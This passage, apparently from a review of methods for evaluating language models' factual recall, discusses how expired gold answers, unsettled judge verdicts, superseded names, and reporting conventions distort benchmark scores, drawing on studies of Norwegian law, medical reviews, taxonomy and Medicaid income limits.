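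Giordano and Razniewski treat contradictions as errors by the model and neutral verdicts as limitations of the test. But a neutral triple can also be an invention, because a reference will rarely contradict details that a model invents about a real subject. When Giordano and Razniewski asked three models about 100 subjects that do not exist, such as the "National Archive of Future Events", GPT-5.4 supplied facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. In the precision test, the share of neutral triples ranged from 14.9% for GPT-5 Nano to 76.2% for Gemma 3 12B. Gaps in the references cannot fully explain this range, since all the models had the same subjects and references, so some models must state more obscure or invented facts than others.

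The contradiction rates are also uncertain. The judge agreed with people on 83% of a small sample, and a 17% error rate could easily change the size of a category that contains only 7% of the triples.

### False claims and unsettled claims

Saeed and Razniewski separated false claims from unsettled ones in a similar way when they checked encyclopedia articles that models had written from memory. Their judge labels each claim as supported, refuted or insufficient. It may choose "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, and must choose "insufficient" if the evidence does not mention the matter. A program also changes "refuted" to "insufficient" if the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". This affected 2.3% of the refuted claims.

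A human expert checked 33 claims per label against the Wikipedia evidence and agreed with 93.9% of the "insufficient" labels, 87.9% of the "supported" labels and 81.8% of the "refuted" labels. Even with strict instructions, the judge sometimes labeled a claim "refuted" when evidence for it was merely missing.

In GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects covered by Wikipedia, the judge found that the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted only 1.2% and could not settle 30.5%. Giordano and Razniewski tested the same model, and their judge marked 61.2% of its triples as supported, 2.0% as contradicted and 36.8% as neutral. The two studies used different subjects, prompts and judges, so this similarity is some evidence that the pattern does not depend on one test's design.

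Saeed and Razniewski calculate two scores from their labels. The true rate is the share of all claims that are supported, and precision is the share of supported claims among those either supported or refuted. Precision, averaged over articles, was 97.1%. If the judge's labels are right, between 68.4% and 98.9% of all claims are true, depending on how many of the unsettled claims are true. Precision is a good estimate of this share only if unsettled claims are true as often as settled ones. This is doubtful, because unsettled claims are often about obscure matters, which models recall less well.

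The share of claims the evidence could not settle grew as the articles moved away from the starting point, an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush. Among subjects one link away, 94.0% of claims were supported and 4.0% had insufficient evidence. Six links away, 56.0% were supported and 43.0% had insufficient evidence, while the refuted share fell from 2.0% to 1.0%. Saeed and Razniewski take this to mean that the model still holds accurate information about these subjects but the evidence does not cover it. The same figures would result if the model produced more false claims about obscure subjects and the evidence did not contradict them.

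More evidence can settle some of these claims. Saeed and Razniewski's online demonstration shows ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supports four and leaves six unsettled, but other websites support five of those six. This example is unusually favourable, though. In a random sample of subjects, including some that Wikipedia does not cover, 42.8% of the claims remained unsettled after Saeed and Razniewski checked up to three web pages for each subject.

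### A ceiling set by the prompt

A prompt can make high recall impossible by asking for too few items. In another part of the study, Boudourides tested how well GPT-4.1 mini could reproduce the 1911 edition of *Roget's Thesaurus*, which sorts words into 1,000 groups called Heads. The model had to list the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each of 30 Heads. The prompt asked for 10 to 20 items per list, but the average Head had 92 words in total. If a Head has 60 nouns, even a perfect list of 20 has a recall of one third.

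| List | Highest possible recall | Measured recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 0.40 | 0.101 | 0.323 |
| Verbs | 0.54 | 0.086 | 0.204 |
| Adjectives | 0.59 | 0.109 | 0.259 |
| Adverbs | 0.54 | 0.056 | 0.097 |

The length limit explains only part of the low recall, since the model reached between a tenth and a quarter of the recall possible within it. The limit does not explain the low precision, because a short answer can still contain the right words.

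The matching rule also accepted only identical words or phrases, so a good synonym that was not in the 1911 edition counted as wrong. For "Dextrality", the thesaurus has words about the right-hand side, such as "starboard", while the model listed words for skill, such as "adroitness". The model reproduced none of the 262 entries that the editors had already marked as obsolete in 1911, compared with 10.8% of the others. Boudourides therefore does not treat the unmatched words as false.

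Asking for more facts can also raise recall and lower precision. When Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-5.4 for 5 to 10 facts about popular subjects and one about obscure ones, its precision was 65.9% and its recall was 20.7%. When they asked for 33 to 66 facts about popular subjects and 3 to 7 about obscure ones, its precision fell to 53.7% and its recall rose to 27.9%. Recall scores from prompts with different length limits are therefore not directly comparable.

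### Deciding whether a statement covers a fact

LLM graders already have trouble with differences in detail when they grade single answers, and long replies make the problem harder. In *LongRecall*, Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025) define recall for long replies as the share of reference facts that at least one of the model's statements covers. One of their examples is a question about influential European film directors. A reply covers Federico Fellini if it calls him "Il Maestro" without using his name, but it does not offer Jean-Luc Godard as an answer if it mentions him only as an influence on someone else.

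The LongRecall method splits the reply into separate facts. For each reference fact, it selects a few candidates with similar wording and asks a language model whether they cover the fact. If they do not, it tries again with candidates that are similar in meaning. The method was tested on 900 cases from a test with list answers, with another language model, Llama 3.3, deciding which matches were correct. LongRecall identified matches with an F1 of 0.86. The same model scored only 0.52 when it received all the facts in one long prompt, partly because it often matched a reference fact to itself. Searching for the names scored 0.78.

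To check whether language models could do this job, Ardestani and colleagues themselves marked 80 pairs of facts from each of two tests and compared their majority verdicts with those of three models. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.87 on one test and 0.85 on the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In most of the disagreements, the people accepted a match that the models rejected. For example, the models rejected a reply that described the location of the town of Pittston correctly but left out Luzerne County, which was in the reference.

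The models' verdict is sometimes better than the human one. In another case, the reference fact was that Finneas O'Connell produced Billie Eilish's song "Bad Guy". The reply described O'Connell's work on Eilish's music videos in general but did not say that he produced the song. The people accepted this reply, while the models rejected it with good reason. In other cases, people were stricter. For example, some models accepted a description of the municipality of Apuí as a match for the Apuí Mosaic, a nearby conservation area, but the people rejected it.

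The judge in BeQu was sometimes strict in the same way. One model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and gave its connections, operator and length, but the judge did not accept this as covering the fact that it is a branch line. In about 7% of the neutral verdicts on recall, the judge's explanation was that the model had not stated the fact explicitly. Accepting all of these would raise average recall from 19% to about 24%.

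## Facts and literatures that change

A gold answer can be right when a question writer records it and wrong a few years later. SelfAware, a 2023 test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions, also includes answerable ones such as "What is the most populated country in the world?" The gold answer is China, but the right answer is now India, so the grader marks an up-to-date reply wrong. The outdated headquarters locations for companies that Li found in Wikidata would have the same effect.

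If the test maker changes the gold answer to India, a model that answers "China" is also marked wrong, this time correctly, but the score doesn't show the difference between the two cases.

| Gold answer | Reply | Mark | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | India | Incorrect | The gold answer has expired |
| India | China | Incorrect | The reply is outdated |
| China | China | Correct | Both are outdated |

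Because of the last case, updating a gold answer can lower a model's score as well as raise it.

### Four dates

A researcher needs four dates to tell these cases apart. The source snapshot is the date of the reference copy that the gold answer comes from. The question date is the date the question asks about. The training cutoff is when the model's training text ends, and the test date is when the model answers.

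An undated question about who runs a company is normally about the present, so its question date is the date of the test, but its gold answer is fixed at the date of the source snapshot. If the company changes its chief executive between those dates, the gold answer becomes outdated. A closed-book model could not have learned about a change made after its training cutoff, so an outdated reply in that case is weak evidence about its memory. If the change came well before the cutoff, an outdated reply is a failure of recall.

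The cutoff is the least certain of the four dates. Developers usually state one, but the training text may contain little about recent events. For example, Anthropic gives July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but 69 of the model's replies in one test gave April 2024 as the end of its knowledge.

### Gold answers that have expired

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how many gold answers had expired in five popular question sets. They had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, those with a verifiable answer that can change. A program then looked up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. It tried Wikipedia first and found the answer there for only 22.3% of the questions. For the others, it split the question into smaller ones and searched Google until a language model judged the evidence sufficient, with a limit of 15 searches.

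Eight models answered the same questions, and an LLM grader compared each reply with both the gold answer and the retrieved answer. Jiang and colleagues calculated three measures, all as shares of the time-sensitive questions:

- The Dataset Drift Score is the share of questions for which the gold answer differs from the retrieved one.
- The Evaluation Misleading Rate (EMR) is the share for which the reply agrees with the retrieved answer but not with the gold answer.
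- The Temporal Alignment Gap (TAG) is the share of replies that agree with the retrieved answer minus the share that agree with the gold answer.

EMR counts the marks a model loses because of expired gold answers. TAG also subtracts the marks the model gains by giving the same expired answer as the key. Multiplying TAG by the share of time-sensitive questions therefore gives how much a model's overall score would change if the test maker updated every gold answer. The last column of the table shows this change for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

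| Question set | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | EMR, GPT-4o-mini | TAG, GPT-4o-mini | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 19.9% | +7.6 | +0.2 |
| BoolQ (2019), yes/no questions | 13.8% | 63.8% | 17.1% | +4.4 | +0.6 |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 24.1% | +13.0 | +1.3 |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 23.1% | +15.6 | +3.1 |
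| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% | +14.9 | +1.7 |

The drift scores are high, but most questions in these sets are not time-sensitive. By this measure, about 0.8% of all gold answers in TriviaQA and about 7% in TruthfulQA had expired.

The drift scores for Natural Questions and BoolQ are probably wrong. On Natural Questions, 37.0% of GPT-4o-mini's replies agreed with the retrieved answer, and 24.1% agreed with it but not with the gold answer, so 12.9% agreed with both. Since 23.9% agreed with the gold answer, 11.0% agreed with the gold answer alone. The two answers must differ whenever a reply agrees with only one of them, so the drift score should be at least 35%, not the published 24.2%. On BoolQ, the same calculation shows that 60.7% of replies agreed with both answers, so the drift score can be at most about 39%, which is lower than the published value. Both published scores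 match, to two decimal places, the share of up-to-date replies from another model, Qwen 2.5 14B, so they may be a copying error.

The retrieved answers are not fully reliable either. Reviewers judged 89.5% of a sample of 105 to be right, but agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6). A wrong retrieved answer will usually differ from the gold answer, so a set with no expired answers could still have a drift score of about 10%. The measure also counts gold answers that were wrong from the start as drift. But it could miss some expired answers, because the prompt for judging the evidence allowed facts that were "not the most recent".

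GPT-4o-mini had the highest EMR on four of the five sets, and Qwen 2.5 14B was slightly ahead of it on SelfAware. A model can lose marks in this way only on current facts it can state, and GPT-4o-mini gave the most up-to-date replies on every set. This explains the results better than Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that newer models are more exposed to the problem, since Llama 3.1 8B came out in the same month as GPT-4o-mini, yet its EMR was between 7.6% and 14.5%.

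Expired gold answers can distort comparisons between models even when they are rare. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 8B's answers matched the gold answers more often than the current ones, so updating the answer key would lower its overall score by 1.7 points. GPT-4o-mini's score would rise by 0.6 points, widening the gap between the two models by 2.3 points.

### Replies that are out of date

A grader needs a record of previously correct answers to distinguish an outdated reply from other wrong ones. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) built such a record for numbers in Norwegian law, including tax rates, student support and age limits. A program extracted the values and the dates on which they applied from an open legal database. Each question asks for one value on a stated date, such as the amount of a certain allowance in kroner.

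The main results cover 880 questions about values that applied between 2001 and 2026. The scorer is an ordinary program, not a language model. It puts each reply into one of four classes:

- A correct reply equals the gold answer.
- An outdated reply equals an earlier value in the recorded history.
- A wrong reply is any other number.
- An uninterpretable reply has no readable answer, or more than one. This class includes refusals.

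| Model | Correct | Outdated | Wrong | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.2% | 6.5% | 40.9% | 12.4% |
| NB-Llama 8B, a small Norwegian model | 8.5% | 1.2% | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 94.0% |

Only 49 of Opus 5.5's 408 wrong replies were values that took effect after the date in the question. The other 359 did not appear in the recorded history. Some of these may be real values from before the record begins, but most are probably guesses or confusions with other rules. If the scorer had used only two classes, someone could easily have blamed the errors on changes in the law.

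The outdated share is also somewhat too low, because old and current values are often the same. In 219 of the 880 questions, the previous value equals the gold answer, as when a tax rate stays the same for two years. A model that has learned only the earlier value still gets these questions right. Another 94 questions have no previous value on record. On the remaining 567, where the previous value differs from the gold answer, about 9% of Opus 5.5's replies were outdated.

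Haiku 4.5 gave a readable number for only 53 questions, and four of those numbers were correct, so its low outdated share does not mean that its knowledge is current. Nicolaysen sampled 30 of the model's uninterpretable replies, and all were refusals.

The scorer also cannot determine why an answer is outdated, as Nicolaysen (2026) notes in *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations*. A model asked for the 2019 value may give the 2018 value because it never learned that the rule changed, or because it knows both values and attaches the wrong year to one of them. Nicolaysen's follow-up compared Google's Gemma 4 with Borealis 2, a version that the National Library of Norway had trained further. Each model gave outdated values on 5.6% of the questions to which it gave a readable answer. Both models also gave some values that were too recent, which a training cutoff cannot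 explain. Gemma 4 did this on 31 questions where Borealis 2 did not, and Borealis 2 did it on four where Gemma 4 did not.

### A result that weakened under a fairer comparison

Nicolaysen's main hypothesis was that models give more outdated values for rules that changed after their training cutoff. The first run could not test it, partly because only one of the 567 usable questions was about a rule that changed after Opus 5.5's cutoff. Nicolaysen therefore planned a second run with older models and published the plan before collecting any replies.

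Five models with stated cutoffs gave 115 readable replies about values that took effect after their cutoffs and 1,877 about earlier values. The share of outdated replies was 17.8 percentage points higher for the later values (95% interval 7.7 to 28.9), which supported the hypothesis under the rule set in advance.

But the newer values had more different earlier values that a reply could match, roughly eight to ten on average, compared with about six for the older group. A model that guessed a plausible number was therefore more likely to match an outdated value by accident in the newer group. In another analysis planned in advance, a reply counted as outdated only if it matched the most recent value that differed from the gold answer, so every question had a single target. The difference fell to 3.9 points, with an interval of −3.6 to 12.7.

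This drop is hard to reconcile with a strong cutoff effect. A model that has missed only the latest change should give the previous value, which the stricter analysis still counts. But that analysis would miss real effects for rules that changed more than once after the cutoff, and the interval is wide enough to include a difference of ten points. The hypothesis held in all the other planned analyses, but none of them used the same target for both groups. Nicolaysen concludes that its support is not robust.

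### When the evidence changes

Scientific knowledge is harder to date than facts about office-holders or tax rates, because an old conclusion can stay in textbooks for decades. Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, asked five recent models for the smallest human chromosome, in English and in Turkish. Five of the ten replies gave the traditional answer, chromosome 22, instead of chromosome 21, which sequencing has shown to be smaller. The same models answered 97.7% of the test's questions correctly.

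Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, looked for this pattern across medicine. They used reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies and updates its reviews as new studies appear. A language model turned each review's aim into a question and labelled its conclusion as supported, refuted or not enough information. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence that long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but a 2019 update found that they may help. Labels had changed for 512 of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and two people checked all 512 by hand.

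Eight models answered the 512 questions, which did not mention a date. Vladika and colleagues scored the same replies twice, first against the most recent outdated label and then against the latest label. The scores are F1 averaged over the three labels.

| Model | Score with old labels | Score with latest labels | Replies matching the old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
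| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

Six of the eight models scored higher against the old labels than the latest ones, but this is weak evidence for Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that models rely on outdated knowledge. A model choosing at random among three labels would match the old one a third of the time, and the measured scores range from 32% to 41%. Most of the differences between a model's old-label and latest-label scores are also small. A general preference for "not enough information" could produce them, because it is the old label for 237 questions but the latest label for only 160.

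Vladika and colleagues suggest that older reviews have had more time to spread across the web. They checked the public training data of OLMo 2 and found that the titles of older reviews occur more often. But OLMo 2 is one of the two models that did better with the latest labels, so frequency cannot be the whole explanation. The results on their full set of 16,501 questions are better support. Average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, and most of the later years are well before the models' training cutoffs.

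### Recalling what a guideline used to recommend

A study of clinical guidelines seems to show the opposite. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that models recall current recommendations much better than old ones. To build their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, they collected successive guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic and had language models extract and check the changes. The benchmark has 721 multiple-choice questions, each of which describes a patient and asks what a guideline from a certain year recommends. The options are the newer recommendation, the older one, two recommendations from neither guideline, and "I don't know".

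To test historical knowledge, Guan and colleagues changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the older recommendation correct. The models' accuracy on these versions was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the originals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 37.7%, and GPT-4.1's from 78.1% to 27.4%.

One of their examples shows why the historical questions may be unfairly hard. A Korean woman has a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. She is not obese under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, because her BMI is below 25. The 2024 guideline also uses waist size and organ problems, and the question treats her as obese under it. Guan and colleagues changed only the year, so the historical version still includes the details that matter under the newer rule, and these point towards the newer answer even for a model that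 knows both guidelines.

The original questions may be easier to guess for the same reason. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, chose the newer recommendation 58% of the time and the older one 23%. It may have learned many of these guidelines, but it could also be choosing the option that best fits the patient or sounds most like modern practice.

### Whether the two medical studies conflict

Vladika and colleagues asked undated questions and counted the old answer as an error, whereas Guan and colleagues stated a year in their questions and counted the old answer as correct in the historical versions. A model could do badly on both tests if it stores several versions of a recommendation without linking each one to its year.

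The fairest comparison is between the undated Cochrane questions and Guan and colleagues' original guideline questions, since both ask for the newer conclusion. Models chose the outdated guideline option between 8% and 27% of the time and the newer one far more often, while the Cochrane replies showed no clear preference for the latest labels. But the guideline questions include the newer recommendation among the options, so a model only has to recognise it. The Cochrane questions ask a model to judge the strength of evidence, and the boundary between "refuted" and "not enough information" is unclear even to people. That boundary was a common source of mistakes in the labels of the full set.

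Both studies found that models did worse on more recent material and that the decline was gradual. Guan and colleagues found no sudden drop at the training cutoff, and suggest that new guidelines appear less often in the training data because fewer people have cited them so far.

Guan and colleagues also tested directly whether models can identify when a recommendation changed. For each year from 2000 to 2026, they asked the models whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline as of that year. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only 3.6% of cases, and in 78.2% its replies followed no recognisable pattern. Neither answer is clearly right for the years before the older guideline existed, but this cannot explain irregular changes between neighbouring years.

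### Retracted papers

A retraction is a sharper change, because the journal withdraws the whole paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. When they identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. Given the titles and abstracts of papers that had not been retracted, the models falsely claimed a retraction 28 times and replied correctly about 48,800 times.

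These figures probably overstate how much the models had forgotten. Many replies said only that the supplied text did not mention a retraction. The prompt told the models to answer "from its title and abstract", so they may have treated the task as reading comprehension rather than a test of recall.

### Dated questions, value histories and refreshed answers

The simplest remedy is to put a date in the question. A gold answer for "the most populated country in 2020" stays correct, and a date can also help the model. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models on 8,746 changes of office-holder recorded in Wikidata. Without a date, the models rated the former holder as more likely than the new one for slightly over half of the changes. When a model preferred the former holder but could produce the new one, adding a date to the prompt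 reversed the preference in 61% to 81% of cases.

Adding a date to the question would not necessarily fix most outdated replies. Hossain and colleagues selected these cases partly because the new holder was the more likely answer when the question included a date. These cases made up only 4% to 10% of the records for which the model showed that it could recall the new holder.

Dates also change what a question tests. A model may know every value of a tax rate and still confuse the years, as the guideline results suggest. Its score on historical values doesn't show whether it can give today's value. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem in SimpleQA by asking only about facts that never change, but such a test can't measure how well a model keeps up with changing facts.

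Value histories make it possible to identify outdated replies, but they take a lot of work to build because every value needs a start date and an end date. Nicolaysen had to reopen the Norwegian set three times to correct dates. In the final check, AI agents extracted 40 entries again without seeing the recorded answers. All 40 values agreed, but only 38 start dates and 31 end dates did. Five questions in the final set had the wrong gold answer for their date, and Nicolaysen excluded them along with 31 others. A check found no wrong answers among the 37 sampled entries that remained in the main set, but the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

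Updating the gold answers keeps a test current, but automatic updates introduce new errors. If Jiang and colleagues' program is right about 90% of the time, it could improve a group of questions where 30% of the gold answers have expired. But it would add more errors than it removed if applied to a whole set where only 3% have expired. Test makers should therefore update only the time-sensitive questions and have people check the changes.

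Each update also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, because a model tested in 2024 and another tested in 2026 will have been marked against different answer keys. To compare them fairly, a researcher has to mark both models' saved replies against the same version of the key. The test maker should also keep the replaced answers, with their dates, as a value history that a grader can use to recognise outdated replies.

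## Naming conventions, reporting conventions and the source of a wrong answer

An answer that differs from the answer key may be an older name for the same thing, or the right figure under another definition. Test makers can allow for ordinary aliases by listing them. Cases are harder when the alternative is also the correct answer to another question. For example, if a model gives 41% as an income limit in one US state, that might be the state's limit from an earlier year or another state's current limit.

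### Old names for the same animal

Until 2016, the scientific name of the green treefrog was *Hyla cinerea*. It is now *Dryophytes cinereus*, but older books and articles use the earlier name, and a model may have learned it from them. The GBIF Backbone, a reference list from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, links outdated names to current ones.

In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) used these links to mark replies in Bio-VQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Its classification section has 890,000 questions about 100,000 photographs, 10,000 from each of ten groups such as birds, reptiles and insects. Most questions ask for the organism's name at one level of the classification, from phylum, which is very broad, down to species.

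Let y be the gold answer, r the reply, and S(r) the set of current names that GBIF gives for r. Strict match is exact match. Soft match also accepts r if y is in S(r).

| Gold answer | Reply | Current names for the reply | Soft match |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dryophytes cinereus* | *Hyla cinerea* | *Dryophytes cinereus* | Accepted |
| Squamata | Reptilia | Squamata, Testudines, Crocodylia, Sphenodontia | Accepted |
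| Squamata | Crocodylia | Crocodylia | Rejected |

S(r) can contain several names because taxonomists sometimes split a group. For example, GBIF now divides the former class Reptilia into four classes: Squamata (lizards and snakes), Testudines (turtles), Crocodylia, and Sphenodontia (the tuatara). The database has 75,315 names with more than one current equivalent.

The lookup must run only from the reply to the current names. If a program treated synonyms as interchangeable and chained them together, Squamata would be equivalent to Reptilia, and Reptilia to Crocodylia, so the program would accept "Crocodylia" for a photograph of a lizard. The one-way rule rejects this reply because Crocodylia is a current name and maps only to itself.

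Giving each gold answer its own list of accepted names avoids the same mistake. *MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a test based on photographs that the public sent to agricultural experts, accepts an identification if it matches the reference name, the scientific name or one of the common names. Even if a list for lizards included "Reptilia", it would not include "Crocodylia".

### How much of the error is old nomenclature

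The difference between the soft and strict scores estimates how many marks models lose by using superseded names. The table gives averages over 18 general models and two versions of BioCLIP-2, a specialist model for identifying species.

| Questions | Strict match | Soft match | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40.0% | 41.6% | 1.5 |
| Phylum | 74.8% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Class | 57.8% | 65.8% | 8.0 |
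| Genus | 29.2% | 29.5% | 0.3 |
| Scientific name | 16.5% | 17.2% | 0.7 |
| All questions on reptiles | 32.3% | 42.2% | 10.0 |
| All questions on birds | 54.9% | 55.0% | 0.1 |

(The gaps come from unrounded scores.)

Old names explain only about one in 40 wrong marks overall, but almost one in five at the class level, where nearly all of them seem to come from the word "Reptilia". Reptiles make up a tenth of the photographs, so if they account for the whole class-level gap of 8 points, models must have answered "Reptilia" for about 80% of reptile photographs. The gap for reptile questions gives the same figure, since 10 points across eight questions per photograph equal 80% of one question. Most of the gap at the phylum level comes from plants, for which GBIF replaced Magnoliophyta with Tracheophyta. BioCLIP-2 gains almost nothing from soft match because it already gives current names.

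Rayeed and colleagues interpret the gap as a measure of the age of a model's training data rather than a failure to identify the organism. This interpretation fits the treefrog well, but cases like it add only 0.7 points to the score for scientific names. "Reptilia" is both older and broader than the gold answer. Soft match gives full credit to a model that answers "Reptilia" for both a lizard and a turtle, even though the model has not shown that it can place them in different classes. The largest part of the gap therefore comes from something like the credit for coarser answers that Yona and colleagues proposed.

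These figures also don't apply directly to closed-book text tests. A model may name the wrong frog because it can't tell from the photograph which frog it is, even if it knows every frog's current name. The general models were right 3.9% of the time when they had to produce the common name themselves, and 64.5% of the time when they chose from four options for the same photographs. Recognition failures raise the total number of errors, so old names could make up a larger share of the errors in a test that described the animal in words.

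The size of the gap also depends on which list of names the test maker uses. *A cross-domain tropical species dataset with Chinese vernacular names* (2026) describes a procedure for resolving disagreements between databases. GBIF may treat an old plant name as a synonym of one current species while Plants of the World Online, another major database, assigns it to a different species. The procedure settles most of these conflicts by a weighted vote between sources and sends some to human reviewers. When the two databases conflict, a soft match based on only one of them would accept a reply that a match based on the other would reject.

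### Income limits in 51 jurisdictions

The treefrog's old name still identifies the right animal, so a grader can reasonably accept it. An old income limit is wrong for someone applying for a benefit today, so a grader should reject it. A researcher who wants to explain the error still has to recognise the limit as out of date.

Numbers also vary with the reporting convention. Statistical offices revise economic figures after publishing them, so a figure for a single month can have several official values. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,353 macroeconomic facts and uses the first published value of each as the gold answer. A model that had learned only a revised value would have the wrong number for this test.

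In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) studied both problems using the example of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each state has its own income limits, which official tables give as percentages of the federal poverty level. The tables may or may not include a 5-point disregard, an allowance added to the limit, so the same rule can appear as, for example, 133% or 138%.

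Feng asked for three quantities in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, as of July 2025:

- For pregnancy, the highest limit for coverage under Medicaid or the related children's programme, including the disregard.
- For infants under one, the highest limit under either programme, including the disregard.
- For parents and caretakers, the published Medicaid standard, excluding the disregard.

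Each question stated the definition, and only the name of the state changed. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all 153 questions twice. The models had no tools and had to answer with only a number, without reasoning first.

The gold answers came from the data book of a federal commission on Medicaid. The pregnancy and infant figures agreed with tables from KFF, a health policy organisation, in 101 of 102 cases. Feng had no second source for the parent figures, which depend on the commission's conversion of dollar amounts into percentages.

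| Quantity | Claude Sonnet 5.5 correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 59% | 57% |
| Infants | 48% | 68% |
| Parents | 21% | 28% |

Both models did worst on the income limit for parents. Many states set this limit in dollars, so its percentage of the poverty level changes whenever that level does, and the models often gave the percentage from an earlier year. KFF's tables also add the disregard to the parent limits, so a model may have learned a figure five points higher than the one Feng asked for. Some of the remaining errors could come from converting dollars to percentages. The scoring required an exact match, so a reply of 40% would be marked wrong if the commission's method gave 41%, even if another reasonable method gave 40%.

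### What to rule out first

A wrong number often fits several explanations, so the order in which a researcher checks them affects the result. Feng fixed the order before collecting the data and assigned each reply to the first category it matched. The table counts the questions on which a model gave the same wrong number both times, using figures from this study and a later paper by Feng on the same data.

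| Order | Category | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unreadable | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Correct | – | – |
| 3 | The same state's current figure under the other convention | 11 | 6 |
| 4 and 5 | The same state's figure from 2018–2024, or a federal threshold (100%, 133% or 138%) | 30 | 22 |
| 6 | Another state's current figure, under either convention | 10 | 25 |
| 7 | None of these | 11 | 15 |
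| | Total | 62 | 68 |

The third category is the closest to a correct answer, because the number corresponds to the current rule in the right state. Feng leaves these replies out of the error count, which gives 51 errors for Claude and 62 for GPT. They are still wrong, because the question specified how to treat the disregard. The fourth category is like the outdated class in Nicolaysen's study of Norwegian law. The fifth covers a few well-known federal thresholds that a model might give for any state.

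A match with another state counts only after these checks. For parents in Oklahoma, for example, Claude answered 41%, which was Oklahoma's own standard in 2018, so Feng's order puts the reply in the fourth category. But 41% is also Iowa's current standard, and someone who only searched for matching states would conclude that Claude had confused the two. Similarly, Claude's answer of 16% for parents in Indiana was Indiana's own standard in 2022, although it also equals the Texas figure with the disregard added.

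Other replies are harder to explain from the state's own records. Claude gave 218% for Indiana. That is Kentucky's limit, and it matches no Indiana figure for the same quantity from 2018 to 2025. For infants in New Mexico, GPT gave 405%, which is New York's figure.

Checking the state's own figures first can undercount cross-state errors and overcount outdated answers. If the sixth category had come before the fourth, the Oklahoma reply would have been counted as a cross-state error, but neither order shows where the number came from.

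### A count that shrinks as the reference grows

Feng then counted the apparent cross-state errors again with four sets of reference values. Each set includes the one before it.

| Own-state figures checked first | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 47 |
| The other convention, and figures from three earlier editions of the data book | 16 | 32 |
| Figures from every edition from 2018 to 2024 (the planned analysis) | 10 | 25 |
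| Any number in the state's rows of the data book | 8 | 15 |

Comparing Claude's wrong answers only with other states would give 37 cross-state errors, but 27 of these have another explanation in the planned analysis. Even a partial history can be misleading, since completing it removed six of Claude's remaining 16 errors and seven of GPT's 32.

Feng concludes, by comparing the first row with the last, that the simple method gives a count three to five times too high. Compared with the planned analysis, the simple count is 3.7 times as high for Claude and 1.9 times as high for GPT. Feng chose to compare these four levels after seeing GPT's replies but before the final run with Claude.

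The last row is the least convincing. There, a reply no longer counts as a cross-state error if its number appears anywhere in the state's own rows, including limits for other groups of people. Adding numbers to a state's list can only lower the count of such errors, and even ten random percentages per state would probably have removed some. Some of GPT's fall from 25 to 15 may therefore be coincidence.

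A model that guesses a plausible Medicaid limit will often match some state's limit by coincidence. Each quantity has only 30 to 36 different values across the 51 jurisdictions, and including both conventions adds more. Feng tested whether figures that a model correctly gave for one state turned up as wrong answers for others. The test could use only the 35 cases in which a single state had the value. Neither model showed a significant effect (p = 0.41 and 0.66), but with so few cases the test could easily have missed one.

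The difference between the two models is also less certain than the counts of 10 and 25 suggest. Feng counted a question only if both replies were identical, which happened for 93% of GPT's questions and 77% of Claude's. GPT ran at a temperature of 0, which makes its output nearly repeatable, while Claude ran at a default setting that Feng could not change. When one cross-state reply was enough to count a question, the totals were 34 for GPT and 27 for Claude, and the difference was no longer significant.

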